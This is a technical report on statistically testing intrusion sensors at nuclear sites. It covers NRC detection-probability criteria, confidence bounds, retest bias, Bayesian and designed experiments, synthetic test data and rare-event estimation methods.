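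Sandia National Laboratories (2015) explains in training slides that a sensor passing 30 out of 30 tests gets a figure of 0.9 mainly because too few tests were run to prove it is any better.

The 30 crossings combine different ways of crossing, and the bound applies to the combination. With five ways, each gets six trials, and six detections out of six support a P_S of only 0.61 for any one of them. A sensor that detects everyone who crosses upright but misses one crawler in five would pass the test 26 percent of the time.

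If the sensor misses any of the 30 crossings, the site checks the system. If it finds a fault, it repairs the fault and makes 30 new crossings. If it finds none, it makes ten more, and 39 detections out of 40 count as a pass. The last row of the guide's table accepts 48 out of 50. Neither row meets the goal under the exact calculation, which supports 0.90 with 92 percent confidence for 39 of 40 and 89 percent for 48 of 50. The whole procedure gives less confidence than either figure, because the sensor gets extra crossings only after it has missed. A sensor whose true P_S is exactly 0.90 has about a 4 percent chance of passing at 30 crossings, 5 percent at 40 and 5 percent at 50, or 14 percent altogether. A site that wants to allow misses and keep 95 percent confidence should decide on 46 or 61 crossings before it starts.

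The NRC has been slow to replace the 1997 version of the guide. After their 2020 review, staff planned a draft of Revision 4 by mid-2021, but the draft, DG-5065, did not come out until February 2023. The NRC's *Public Meeting Announcement* (2023) announced a one-hour webinar on it for the industry and the public that April. Three years later Horowitz still described Revision 4 as forthcoming, and the NRC's list of September 2026 did not include it.

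A final version would probably change little about the number of crossings, because the draft keeps the 90/95 goal, the 30-of-30 test and the table of retests, including its weak rows. It also applies the same goal to tunnel detectors. The criterion extends beyond existing plants, because the guidance for the NRC's new licensing route for advanced reactors cites Regulatory Guide 5.44. Both versions of the guide allow other test methods if the site documents them fully and the NRC approves them. The security rules that the NRC proposed in June 2026 would replace many detailed prescriptions with performance criteria, so measured results may become more important.

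### What the DMA results support

Russell (2026), in *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors*, gives an example of the arithmetic from tests of Sandia's Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), an algorithm that combines several sensors. DMA monitored ground beyond a fence while test intruders walked at about 0.3 metres a second, ran at 3 metres a second or more, crawled on hands and knees, or crawled on their bellies. It detected all 35 attempts of each type. The slides give the sensing probability for each type as 92 percent at 95 percent confidence.

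That figure again comes from the zero-miss rule, 0.05^(1/35) = 0.918. It is a lower bound limited by the number of attempts, and the system may well be much better. The result is stronger than the NRC's model test requires, since each type of movement has its own 35 crossings instead of a share of 30. We can also say with 95 percent confidence that all four types are above 0.918, because if any type were at or below that value, the chance of a perfect record would have been at most 5 percent. Pooling the 140 crossings would raise the bound to 0.979, but only for intruders who choose among the four types at random, which a real adversary has no reason to do.

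The test did not cover jumping or rolling, which are on the NRC's list, and it provides little evidence about other sites. It also recorded nuisance alarms for only 28 hours. *False Alarm Testing for Radiation Detection Systems* (Leber and Pibida, 2020) uses the Poisson distribution for detectors that run continuously, and that distribution gives the equivalent of the zero-miss rule for events in time. If alarms occur at random at an average of r a day, the chance of none in t days is e^(−rt), so t days without an alarm support a rate below 3.0 / t. For one zone, 28 hours without a nuisance alarm would support only a rate below 2.6 a day. Showing a rate below two a day, the total of the NRC's goals for false and nuisance alarms, would take 36 hours without an alarm.

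A second, larger series at a mock-up of a small modular reactor site had 408 tests straight across the boundary, 120 at the corners and 48 on a diagonal. Russell reports that the results exceeded the DOE's perimeter requirements. The diagonal approach is still the least certain of the three, because even 48 detections in 48 tests would support a detection probability of only 0.94.

In the slides, Russell also reports that DMA improved drone detection by 10 to 83 percent. These are relative gains, not detection rates. The 83 percent gain is for a radar that detected 23 percent of drones by itself and 42 percent when DMA combined it with a radio-frequency sensor.

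Russell presents DMA as AI, but the methods on the slides (Bayesian techniques, clustering and multi-hypothesis tracking) do not show whether it is a learned sensor. Either way, the crossing results fairly measure the combined system, but they do not provide a separate P_S for a video model inside it.

### How often a good sensor fails

Camera 1 of the notional site has a true P_S of 0.90, and it would fail the 30-of-30 test 96 times in 100. The test is meant to work this way, because a sensor that only just meets the requirement cannot reliably demonstrate it, however many crossings the site makes. Better sensors also fail surprisingly often. A sensor with a true P_S of p passes with probability p^30, which is 21 percent for p = 0.95, 55 percent for 0.98 and 74 percent for 0.99.

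Leber and Pibida distinguish two risks in any such test. The confidence level controls the consumer's risk, which is that a bad system passes. Only the size and design of the test control the producer's risk, which is that a good system fails. Leber and Pibida assume the system is bad and look for data to disprove it, so a failed test means the evidence was insufficient. It doesn't show that the system is bad.

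This table gives the percentage of sensors that pass each test, by their true P_S:

| Test | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 crossings, no misses | 4 | 21 | 55 | 74 |
| NRC table, with retests at 40 and 50 | 14 | 57 | 93 | 99 |
| 46 crossings, one miss allowed | 5 | 32 | 77 | 92 |
| 61 crossings, two misses allowed | 5 | 41 | 88 | 98 |
| 103 crossings, five misses allowed | 5 | 59 | 98 | over 99 |

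The NRC's retests help good sensors pass, but they have a drawback, shown in the first column. Larger tests help good sensors almost as much without that drawback. The 30-crossing test reaches 90/95 with the fewest crossings, but it suits only a sensor that almost never misses.

If a site's perimeter has 20 zones and every one has a true P_S of 0.99, about five will fail the 30-of-30 test in each round on average, and the chance that all 20 pass is about one in 400. With a learned sensor, a manager who sees five failures may well lower the alarm threshold, which would increase nuisance alarms even though nothing was wrong with the sensors.

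### Testing until the sensor passes

A tempting response to a failed test is to run it again. For a sensor with a true P_S of 0.90, each run of 30 crossings has a 4.2 percent chance of success, so the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.042)^10 ≈ 0.35

The site could then truthfully report 30 detections out of 30, but the actual confidence would be far below 95 percent. A tester who abandons each attempt at the first miss needs only about ten crossings per attempt on average, or fewer than 100 for all ten. The complete record of those crossings would show a miss about every tenth time, which correctly implies a detection probability of about 90 percent.

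This mistake is easy to make with learned sensors, even without bad intent. A developer may train ten versions of a model, test each with the same number of crossings and deliver the one that passed. If all ten have a P_S of 0.90, there is the same 35 percent chance that at least one passes. Using one set of crossings to choose the version and a fresh set to measure it avoids this problem. Changing the threshold after a failure also creates a new sensor, which needs 30 new crossings and a new count of nuisance alarms. In every case, the test report has to include the failed attempts.

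### Sequential designs

In a fixed design, the tester sets the number of crossings and the permitted misses beforehand. A sequential design lets the tester stop early according to a rule also set beforehand. The simplest version stops a 61-crossing test at the third miss, when failure is certain, which saves work without changing either risk.

In Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, the tester chooses a detection probability for a bad sensor, say 0.90, and for a good one, say 0.98. After each crossing, the tester calculates how much more likely the results so far are with the good sensor than with the bad one. A detection multiplies that ratio by 0.98/0.90 and a miss multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, so one miss cancels about 19 detections. The tester can therefore keep a score, starting at zero, that rises by 1 for each detection and falls by 19 for each miss. For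 a 5 percent risk of passing the bad sensor and a 10 percent risk of failing the good one, the sensor passes when the score reaches +34 and fails when it reaches −27 or lower.

A sensor passes after 34 crossings with no misses and fails immediately if it misses two of the first 13. On average, the test takes about 50 crossings for a sensor with a detection probability of 0.98 and about 30 for one at 0.90. A fixed-length test with similar error risks needs 76 crossings and allows up to three misses.

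The test does save crossings, but it has no upper limit on its length, so the tester has to add one and recalculate the risks. Stopping early also means testing the sensor in fewer conditions. If it passes after 34 crossings on one dry night, the tester has learned nothing about how it performs in rain. The NRC's table of retests is also a sequential design, but its pass marks don't account for the extra chances to pass.

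### Bayesian designs and borrowed evidence

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believes about P_S before the test, and updates it with the results. The usual prior for this problem is a beta distribution, whose parameters a and b act as counts of imaginary detections and misses. If the test adds s detections and m misses, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters a + s and b + m. The assessor can then state the probability that P_S is above 0.90, which the Clopper-Pearson bound does not give.

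Lu calls the choice of prior both a challenge and an added flexibility, and discusses three priors meant to contain little information. With no misses, an analyst who wants a 95 percent probability that P_S is above 0.90 needs 18 crossings under the Jeffreys prior (equivalent to half a detection and half a miss), 28 under the uniform prior (one of each) and 43 under the Agresti prior (two of each). Because the choice among these priors can more than double the number of crossings needed, the tester should fix the prior in writing along with that number.

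The method is attractive because the prior can include evidence from elsewhere, such as a vendor's trials. Suppose a vendor's sensor detected 190 of 200 intruders at the vendor's own test range. Added to a uniform prior at full weight, those trials give a 99 percent probability that P_S is above 0.90 before the site has run any crossings. If the site then runs 30 crossings and the sensor misses four, the probability is still about 98 percent. If the analyst instead counts each vendor crossing as a tenth of a site crossing, the same results give only 40 percent. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the weight, which is a judgement about whether the vendor's crossings resemble the site's.

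That judgement deserves suspicion. Sandia National Laboratories warn trainees that sales staff often quote a detection probability of 0.97, and that the number is useless without a good description of the test. Supporting it at 95 percent confidence would take 99 crossings without a miss. A vendor's data deserve some weight if they come from the same model version, threshold and camera settings, and from similar intruders and ground. At a tenth of full weight, the 200 vendor crossings reduce the number of site crossings needed without a miss from 28 to 25, a saving too small to be worth arguing over with a regulator.

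Simulated crossings are even weaker evidence, because the analyst can generate any number of them, and at full weight they would outweigh all the live results. They can reasonably support a low-weight prior if the site has staged some of the same crossings live and the sensor missed about as often in both. They are probably more useful before the test, for finding the approaches that need the most live crossings.

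### Using scores instead of counts

Gilliam and colleagues conclude that demonstrating a detection probability close to 1 would take impossibly many pass-fail tests, and that the tester should then look for another method. One candidate is to record how strongly the sensor responded as well as whether it did. Lu notes that a statistical model of measured responses can give a more precise estimate from fewer tests, if the model fits.

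A learned sensor produces suitable numbers because each crossing has a decisive score. Camera 1 needs three frames out of ten to score above 0.50, so its decisive score is the third-highest in the best run of ten frames. Suppose this score averages 0.80 over 30 crossings, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The threshold is then three standard deviations below the average, so P_S is about 0.999 if the scores are normally distributed. Counting detections from the same crossings supports a P_S of only 0.905.

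The gain depends entirely on the shape of the distribution in a region where the tester has no data. Relying on that shape is a reasonable risk with a microwave sensor, but a person detector may score a separate group of intruders near zero. If that group makes up 5 percent of all intruders, there is a 21 percent chance that 30 crossings will include none of them, and the estimate of 0.999 would then be too high by at least 0.049.

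## Choosing test conditions and counting independent trials

A test can leave out the intruders that a sensor detects poorly, either by chance or because of who crosses, where and when. The zero-miss rule assumes independent crossings drawn from the conditions the claim covers, but in practice two or three colleagues may make all the crossings on one evening, at one stretch of fence.

In *Security Technology Testing and Evaluation Manual*, a guide from Sandia, Aragon, Baum and colleagues (2021) work through a model test that departs from the rule in this way. One small person crosses the field of view of a single indoor body-heat sensor three times at each of 11 distances. The sensor detects all 33 crossings, from which they conclude that P_S is at least 91 percent at 95 percent confidence. That conclusion is reasonable for this person, this unit and this room. But three detections in three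 crossings support a P_S of only 37 percent at any one distance, at the same confidence, and the sensor might detect another person more or less reliably at every distance. The "small" person also weighed 68 kg, while the manual's own category for small people is about 45 kg.

### Three walkers, thirty crossings

A walker brings the same height, gait and coat to every crossing, so the results tend to repeat. The within-walker correlation, ρ, measures how strongly. It is 0 if the result of one crossing doesn't help predict the same walker's next result, and 1 if the sensor detects each walker either always or never. If a sensor misses one crossing in ten and ρ = 0.5, a walker it misses on one crossing has a 55 percent chance of being missed on the next.

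The usual correction comes from survey sampling. For n crossings in total and m by each walker,

effective trials = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Three walkers who cross ten times each, with ρ = 0.5, give 30 / 5.5, or about 5.5 independent trials. The zero-miss rule then supports a P_S of 0.05^(1/5.45) ≈ 0.58, where the tester thought it supported 0.90. More walkers help a great deal, and more crossings by the same walkers hardly at all:

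| Walkers × crossings each | Effective trials | P_S that a perfect record supports |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 5.5 | 0.58 |
| 3 × 100 | 5.9 | 0.60 |
| 6 × 5 | 10 | 0.74 |
| 10 × 3 | 15 | 0.82 |
| 30 × 1 | 30 | 0.90 |

However often the three walkers cross, their crossings count as at most 3/ρ = 6 independent trials. If each person crosses ten times, the site needs 16 people to get back to 29 independent trials.

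The correction is a rule of thumb. A fuller model, which draws each walker's detection rate from a beta distribution, gives 0.69 for the three walkers. In that model, a sensor with a true P_S of 0.90 has a 41 percent chance of detecting all 30 of their crossings, compared with 4 percent if the crossings were independent.

The value of 0.5 for ρ is invented, and a tester with a perfect record cannot replace it with a measured one. Estimating ρ requires comparing the variation in results between walkers with the overall variation, and there is no variation when every crossing is detected. A nearly perfect sensor would probably produce ten detections for each of three walkers, but so would a sensor that always detects those three people and never detects a fourth. A learned sensor's scores offer some help because they differ between crossings even when the alarms do not. If the scores cluster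 tightly by walker, the tester should suspect that misses would too, although the two correlations need not be equal.

### Easy and hard conditions

Nights cluster crossings as walkers do. The notional site needs a simple model of this, so suppose that 90 percent of crossings at camera 1 take place in easy conditions, where the camera misses 2 percent of intruders, and 10 percent in hard conditions, where it misses 82 percent. The average miss rate is

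0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10

and P_S is still 0.90. Whether this camera passes a 30-of-30 test depends almost entirely on how the tester picks the crossings:

| How the tester picks the 30 crossings | Chance of 30 detections |
|---|---|
| All in easy conditions | 55% |
| All on one night picked at random | 49% |
| Conditions picked at random for each crossing | 4% |
| 29 easy, 1 hard | 10% |
| 27 easy, 3 hard | 0.3% |

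The binomial rule applies only to the test in the third row. In the second row, conditions last all night, so crossings on the same night have a correlation of 0.64 and the 30 crossings are worth about one and a half independent trials.

According to *Introduction to Interior and Exterior Sensors*, a set of Sandia training slides (Bishop, 2008), a sensor's P_D depends on the target's size and speed, the hardware, installation, sensitivity setting, weather, maintenance and method of intrusion. The IAEA calls for performance tests in different environmental conditions, by day and by night. Aragon and colleagues recommend testing in ideal conditions first, then in degraded ones such as rain or fog, and then for vulnerabilities. They recommend spending about a tenth of a component's testing budget on the vulnerability tests. If the sensor fails in ideal conditions, testing normally stops there,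 which saves money.

For degraded conditions they suggest repeating a subset of the ideal tests, since hundreds of crossings in a storm are impractical. Even a small subset is useful. Three hard crossings would have a 99 percent chance of exposing the notional camera's weakness, but only about a 50 percent chance of exposing a milder one, a miss rate of 20 percent. The tester must not enter the figure from the ideal stage into the data library as the sensor's P_S.

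### Designed experiments

A designed experiment changes several factors at once according to a plan, so every crossing provides data on all of them. Mitchiner, Snell and Griffin (2007), in *Characterization of Intrusion Detection System Performance using Design of Experiments*, proposed this at Sandia as an alternative to 30-of-30 testing. They objected that the standard test gives only a pass or fail, takes a lot of labour, leaves out weather and cannot show how variables interact.

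In their example, they tested a long-range radar and chose seven factors with two values each: vegetation height, number of targets, starting distance, speed, and the radar's mounting height, tilt and scan angle. They tested 16 of the 128 possible combinations, three times each, and recorded the walker's distance from the radar at first detection. These 48 crossings covered all seven factors, whereas their 30-of-30 tests on the same radar took 150 crossings to produce five values of P_S, each for a single condition.

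Averaging their published results by vegetation and mounting height gives:

| | Radar at 1.2 m | Radar at 4.6 m |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetation 30 cm high | 1,272 m | 1,273 m |
| Vegetation 120 cm high | 456 m | 1,137 m |

Raising the radar does nothing over short vegetation and more than doubles the range over tall vegetation. This is an interaction, an effect of one factor that depends on the value of another. Mitchiner and colleagues noticed signs of it, but the equation they fitted has only separate effects:

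distance (m) = 588.73 − 17.67 × vegetation (inches) + 16.46 × mounting height (feet) + 0.56 × starting distance (m)

For tall vegetation, a high radar and a start at 1,200 metres, the equation predicts about 660 metres, but the two tested combinations of this kind gave 1,165 and 1,184 metres. For short vegetation it predicts 1,296 metres, which is farther away than the walker started. Such equations were intended to let analysts estimate performance in untested conditions, but this one doesn't describe even the tested conditions well.

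With these 16 combinations, a tester cannot distinguish the joint effect of vegetation and mounting height from that of speed and scan angle, or from that of tilt and number of targets. For a radar, an engineer can use physics to attribute the effect to vegetation and mounting height, because tall plants block a low beam. A tester of a learned sensor usually has no such argument and needs enough combinations to tell the three joint effects apart.

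Mitchiner and colleagues also acknowledge that some combinations of conditions are hard to find at a site and others make no sense, such as a high-speed belly crawl. These are minor problems, and a good test plan leaves out the combinations that make no sense. Their case against 30-of-30 testing seems right, but the equation needs interaction terms and a check against new crossings before anyone relies on it.

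For a camera the result of a crossing is a detection or a miss, and the usual model for that is logistic regression. With two factors, each 0 or 1, it reads

ln[P_S / (1 − P_S)] = b0 + b1 × night + b2 × rain + b12 × night × rain

Suppose the hard conditions at the notional site are wet nights, and the camera detects 98 percent of intruders on dry days, dry nights and wet days. Then b0 is 3.9, b1 and b2 are zero and b12 is −5.4, which brings P_S on a wet night down to 0.18. A tester who starts from a dry day and changes one thing at a time would try a dry night and a wet day, get 98 percent both times, and conclude that neither darkness nor rain matters.

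Such a model can't be fitted if the sensor detects every crossing, because fitting requires misses. Mitchiner and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring a distance. For a camera, the tester can fit the decisive score of each crossing or the time to the alarm. Both show the camera getting worse before it starts to miss crossings, though a learned model may also fail abruptly.

### How the cells multiply

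A cell is one combination of test conditions. A modest list for a camera might have three levels of light, three kinds of weather, three ranges, two backgrounds, three kinds of clothing and the NRC's five ways of crossing. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 810 cells. Supporting a detection probability of 0.90 in each cell would take 29 crossings without a miss, or 23,490 crossings in total. At five minutes each, that is about a year of full-time work, and some of the weather conditions might not occur when needed.

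The tester can fit one logistic model to all the cells together instead of making a separate claim about each cell. The model needs 14 terms for the main effects alone and 82 with pairwise interactions. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten misses per term. If the sensor misses one crossing in ten, the tester would need about 1,400 crossings for 14 terms and 8,200 for 82.

A smaller plan tests every pair of levels together at least once, which takes only about 20 crossings for this list. Such a plan always includes a wet night, and one crossing in those conditions has an 82 percent chance of exposing the notional weakness. The plan would often miss a weakness that appears only when three factors combine, so it works better for finding weaknesses than for measuring them. If a cell looks suspicious, the tester should measure it with new crossings, as when choosing between model versions.

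How to divide the crossings between cells depends on what the assessor wants to know. Suppose the tester of camera 1 can afford 100 crossings, knows that hard conditions make up 10 percent of the time, and weights the results accordingly. The standard errors, which measure the typical size of the error in an estimate, are then:

| Easy / hard crossings | Error in the average P_S | Error in P_S for hard conditions |
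|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| 77 / 23 | 0.016 | 0.08 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.019 | 0.05 |

The 77/23 split gives the most accurate average. The even split estimates the average almost as accurately and the hard conditions much more accurately, so it is the more sensible default. It works only for conditions that can be tested at the site during the test period. Snow may be months away, and conditions that occur a few times a decade need rare-event methods.

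### Testing segment by segment

Location is a factor with many levels. In Aragon and colleagues' outdoor example, a person crosses a microwave beam at 36 positions about three metres apart, once for each way of moving. They interpret 36 detections out of 36 as a detection probability of 92 percent. Spreading out the crossings is a good way to look for gaps in the beam, but it tests each position only once for each way of moving.

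Jacyna and Rosen (2016), in *Developing Bayesian-based Confidence Bounds for Non-identically Distributed Observations using the Lyapunov Condition*, take up the same difficulty for a surveillance system that covers a large region. Each segment i has its own detection probability. The tester runs N_i trials there and gets n_i detections, starting from a uniform prior. The estimate for the whole region is a weighted average,

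m = Σ w_i × (n_i + 1) / (N_i + 2)

where w_i is the share of intruders that the analyst expects in segment i. The variance has a similar formula, and the average is close to normally distributed even with one trial on each of ten segments, so the confidence statement takes a few lines of arithmetic.

The uniform prior adds one imaginary detection and one imaginary miss to every segment, so it has a large effect when there are many segments. Thirty detections in a single segment give an estimate of 31/32, or 0.97. The same 30 detections, one in each of 30 segments, give 2/3, with a 95 percent lower bound of about 0.60. An analyst who believes that neighbouring segments perform similarly should use a prior that lets results from one segment inform the others.

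The weights are a bigger obstacle for a nuclear site. If 19 zones have a P_S of 0.95 and one has a P_S of zero, the average is 0.90, but path analysis assumes that the adversary will find the zone with zero. Segment-level results are therefore most useful when the analyst keeps them separate and enters each zone's value on the paths that cross it.

### Recorded, staged and synthetic crossings

Making 23,490 live crossings is impractical, so testers look for substitutes. The simplest is to replay video of earlier crossings through the model. Replays are excellent for comparing two model versions because both receive identical images. However, repeating a replay through the same version adds no independent trials, because that version will normally give the same answer every time. Replays also keep the camera settings from the day of recording.

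Staged weather is a step closer to live testing if the staging is realistic. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), on rain tests for automated driving, argues for comparing the artificial rain with measured natural rain instead of relying on the rain machine's intensity setting alone, and then checking that the detector's results follow the same pattern in both.

Synthetic video promises the most because a computer can produce any cell on request. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) point out that a tester using synthetic data can change one factor while holding everything else fixed, which is nearly impossible outdoors. They also note that researchers have studied synthetic images much less for testing detectors than for training them, that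 conclusions depend on how faithful the simulation is, and that the gap between synthetic and real data may never close completely.

The most encouraging evidence for cameras is from *Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and colleagues, 2026). They took raw images of people in good light, darkened them by computer and simulated the camera's sensor noise. To check the method, they matched these with images of people of similar size taken in real darkness, 500 at a time, and ran a detector on both. Counting a box as correct if it overlapped the annotator's by at least 50 percent, average precision was 0.62 on the synthetic images and 0.63 on the real ones. At 75 percent overlap, it was 0.29 and 0.24, perhaps because annotators draw boxes less accurately in dark pictures.

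Pais and colleagues then used the method to go beyond their real test set, on which the detector did about equally well at all light levels. On synthetic images with the camera's gain held fixed, the detector's performance fell steadily with the light and reached zero in near-darkness. When they raised the gain as an automatic camera would, the detector lost about a third of its performance but never failed completely. The synthetic images revealed some weakness that the real test set had missed, but mostly they revealed a dependence on the gain setting, which is useful for a site to know.

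Darkening a real photograph changes little of the scene, but test results are less reassuring when a computer generates more of it. *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) describes an assembly-part detector trained only on synthetic images. Its recall was 98.5 percent on synthetic test images and 75.5 percent on real ones. A tester who had only the synthetic images would have expected the detector to miss about one part in 70, but it missed about one in four in the real images.

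Detectors can score lower or higher on generated pictures than on real ones. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using pictures from drone height. All four road-debris detectors scored lower on the generated pictures, mainly because they raised more false alarms. All four detectors of people and vehicles scored higher, and the one that ranked first on real pictures ranked last on generated ones. The real and generated pictures showed different scenes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generating them. Still, a site choosing among these four by their scores on generated pictures would not have chosen the one that did best on real pictures. The generated scenes also had far too few small targets, and one group had no pedestrians, although 81 percent of the corresponding real pictures had some. Small, distant people are probably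 among the hardest cases for a perimeter camera.

Posture also seems to matter. *BodyBridge* (2026) added about 900 generated street frames to a pedestrian detector's training set. This made no real difference when the generated bodies kept their intended poses well, and made the detector slightly worse when they did not. The experiment concerned training, but posture matters at least as much in a test of crawling intruders.

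The evidence for thermal cameras is thinner and mostly indirect. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) reports that rendering software differs from real long-wave infrared sensors in how it treats the spread of heat, the compression of bright and dark values, and sensor noise. *Thermal-Det* (2026) describes a detector trained only on synthetic thermal images that detected people in real thermal images nearly as well as a general-purpose detector fine-tuned for the task. This is good evidence that synthetic thermal people look enough like real ones to train a model, but it does not show whether a detector misses them about as often.

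Synthetic crossings are least informative when they reveal no problems. In tests of a robot's navigation model, *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) found 28 disturbances that were harmless in simulation but drove the physical robot out of bounds. The simulation missed about a third of the real failures. Synthetic crossings can therefore suggest that detection is weak in a cell, but they can't establish that it is adequate.

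Synthetic variants of the same crossing are also clustered. If a tester makes 100 variants of each of 30 recorded crossings, and results from the same crossing have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 results are worth at most 60 independent trials. Before relying on synthetic results, a site should compare them with live results one crossing at a time, because the miss rates can be similar even when the misses fall on different crossings. Suppose the camera misses 12 of 60 live crossings and 12 of their 60 synthetic copies, but only three of the misses are on the same crossings. Chance alone would produce about three shared misses, so the synthetic copies do not show which crossings the camera will miss.

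## Whether rare conditions can be sampled

Wet nights make up a tenth of the time at the notional site, so a tester can get crossings in the rain by waiting. Other conditions last only a few hours a year, so testers can't plan 30 crossings around them. Engineers can estimate the probability of rare failures in buildings and aircraft from fairly few trials, and researchers have adapted their methods to self-driving cars. Whether these methods help with a camera depends on why the condition is rare.

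### Three kinds of rarity

Some rare conditions are natural and have a known frequency. A weather station near the site might record dense fog for about nine hours a year, or one hour in a thousand. Other natural conditions, such as steam from a new vent drifting across the picture, occur at some rate, but nobody has counted them because nobody thought of them. An adversary chooses or creates a third kind of condition, such as the hour, the route, the clothing and the way of moving. These have no fixed frequency, because the adversary's choices depend on what they know about the site and may change when the site does.

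Methods for estimating a rare miss rate start from a probability distribution over possible conditions. Only natural conditions with a known frequency have such a distribution.

An adversary can also choose to arrive in fog. Suppose a camera misses everybody in dense fog. For an intruder who arrives at a random hour, fog raises the miss rate by at most 0.001, which hardly matters if the camera already misses one intruder in ten. For an intruder who waits for fog, P_S is zero. Path analysis therefore needs the miss rate within each bad condition more than the average over all conditions.

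### What plain sampling costs

The plain method, direct Monte Carlo, draws conditions at their natural frequencies, runs a crossing in each and counts the misses. If the true miss rate is p and the tester runs N crossings, the typical relative error of the estimate is

√[(1 − p) / (N × p)]

A tester needs about a million trials to estimate a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 with a typical error of 10 percent, as Zuev (2015) calculates in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*. That many trials should produce about 100 misses, and the typical error in a count of 100 is 10.

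A million live crossings of five minutes each would take nine and a half years of continuous testing. A simulator that needs one second per crossing would finish in under 12 days, which is feasible once but hardly for every new model version. The faster methods are all designed to produce misses with far fewer simulated crossings.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester runs bad conditions much more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. Each crossing gets a weight, which is the natural probability of its conditions, p(x), divided by the probability with which the tester picked them, q(x):

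miss rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ miss_i × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

Here miss_i is 1 if the sensor missed the intruder on crossing i and 0 if it did not. Take a camera that misses nobody in clear weather and one intruder in ten in dense fog. Its true miss rate is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. The tester simulates 2,000 crossings, half of them in fog:

| | Fog | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequency, p | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Share of test crossings, q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
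| Weight, p/q | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Crossings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misses | 100 | 0 |

The estimate is (100 × 0.002 + 0 × 1.998) / 2,000 = 0.0001, with a typical error of just under 10 percent. Plain sampling needs a million crossings for the same precision, about 500 times as many.

The method depends on the tester having picked the right condition. Suppose the camera also misses one intruder in 10,000 in clear weather, which doubles its true miss rate to 0.0002. The 1,000 clear crossings have a 90 percent chance of containing no such miss. The tester then gets about 0.0001 again, with the same small apparent error, and reports half the true rate. Most of the remaining tests contain a single clear-weather miss, whose weight of 1.998 raises the estimate to about 0.0011, more than five times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, but almost every individual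 estimate is wrong.

Statisticians know both faults well. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) proves that if the sampling overlooks an important failure region, the estimate can be too low with no sign of this in the results. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which concerns rare outputs of language models, describes the instability that arises when the sampling puts too little probability on part of the failure region. The weights there become extremely large, and the estimate can collapse.

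A tester can limit the weights by drawing some crossings at their natural frequencies. If a tenth of the crossings are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10. This does little to find the overlooked region, though, because these crossings reveal rare misses as slowly as plain sampling does.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation requires a number that shows how close each crossing came to failing, but the tester doesn't need to know where the failures are. A learned sensor provides this number, the decisive score. Camera 1 misses a crossing if the crossing's decisive score is below 0.50.

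Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed the method for structures such as tall buildings in earthquakes. Applied to the camera, the steps that Zuev sets out are:

1. Simulate 1,000 crossings at natural frequencies and sort them by decisive score. Probably none is below 0.50, but the lowest 100 are below, say, 0.78. The probability of scoring below 0.78 is therefore about 0.1.
2. Start from each of those 100 crossings and change its conditions slightly at random, for example with a little less light. Accept or reject each change by a rule that keeps conditions in their natural proportions, and go back to the previous crossing if the new one scores above 0.78. Nine such steps from each of the 100 give 1,000 crossings in total, all below 0.78.
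3. Take the lowest 100 of these, which gives a new limit of, say, 0.67. The probability of scoring below 0.67, given a score below 0.78, is again about 0.1.
4. Repeat until at least 100 of the 1,000 crossings score below 0.50.

If this happens after three limits and 120 of the last 1,000 crossings are misses, the estimated miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.00012, and the estimate takes 3,700 crossings instead of a million. In Zuev's example, the true probability that a sum of two random numbers exceeds a limit is one in ten billion. The method estimated 1.58 in ten billion from 9,100 samples. That is 58 percent too high, but plain sampling with 9,100 samples would almost certainly have returned zero.

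The method moves towards failure in small steps, so it works well if the detector's score falls gradually as the light fades. It may miss a separate group of intruders whom the detector scores near zero, because no gradual decline in score leads to them. If that group makes up 1 in 10,000 crossings, there is a 90 percent chance that the first 1,000 sampled crossings include none of it, and the method may then give the probability of a milder weakness instead.

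Separate failure regions are common in practice, according to *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), which combines subset simulation with importance sampling to cover several of them. But a method that works outwards from its samples is likely to miss a region that none of them are near.

### Adaptive stress testing

Finding a failure, finding the likeliest failure and estimating how often failures occur are different tasks, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) sorts the available methods by them. Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest failure. It treats a crossing as a sequence of moments and uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. For a camera it would go like this:

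1. The simulator resets to the start of a crossing.
2. At each moment, the learning program chooses a disturbance, such as a change in the rain or in the intruder's movement.
3. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance and whether the crossing has ended in a miss.
4. The program earns more reward for more probable disturbances and pays a large penalty if the camera detects the intruder.
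5. After many crossings, the program settles on the most probable sequence it can find that ends in a miss.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system and searched for the most likely paths to a near mid-air collision. An extension finds failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would suit a site comparing an old model version with a new one.

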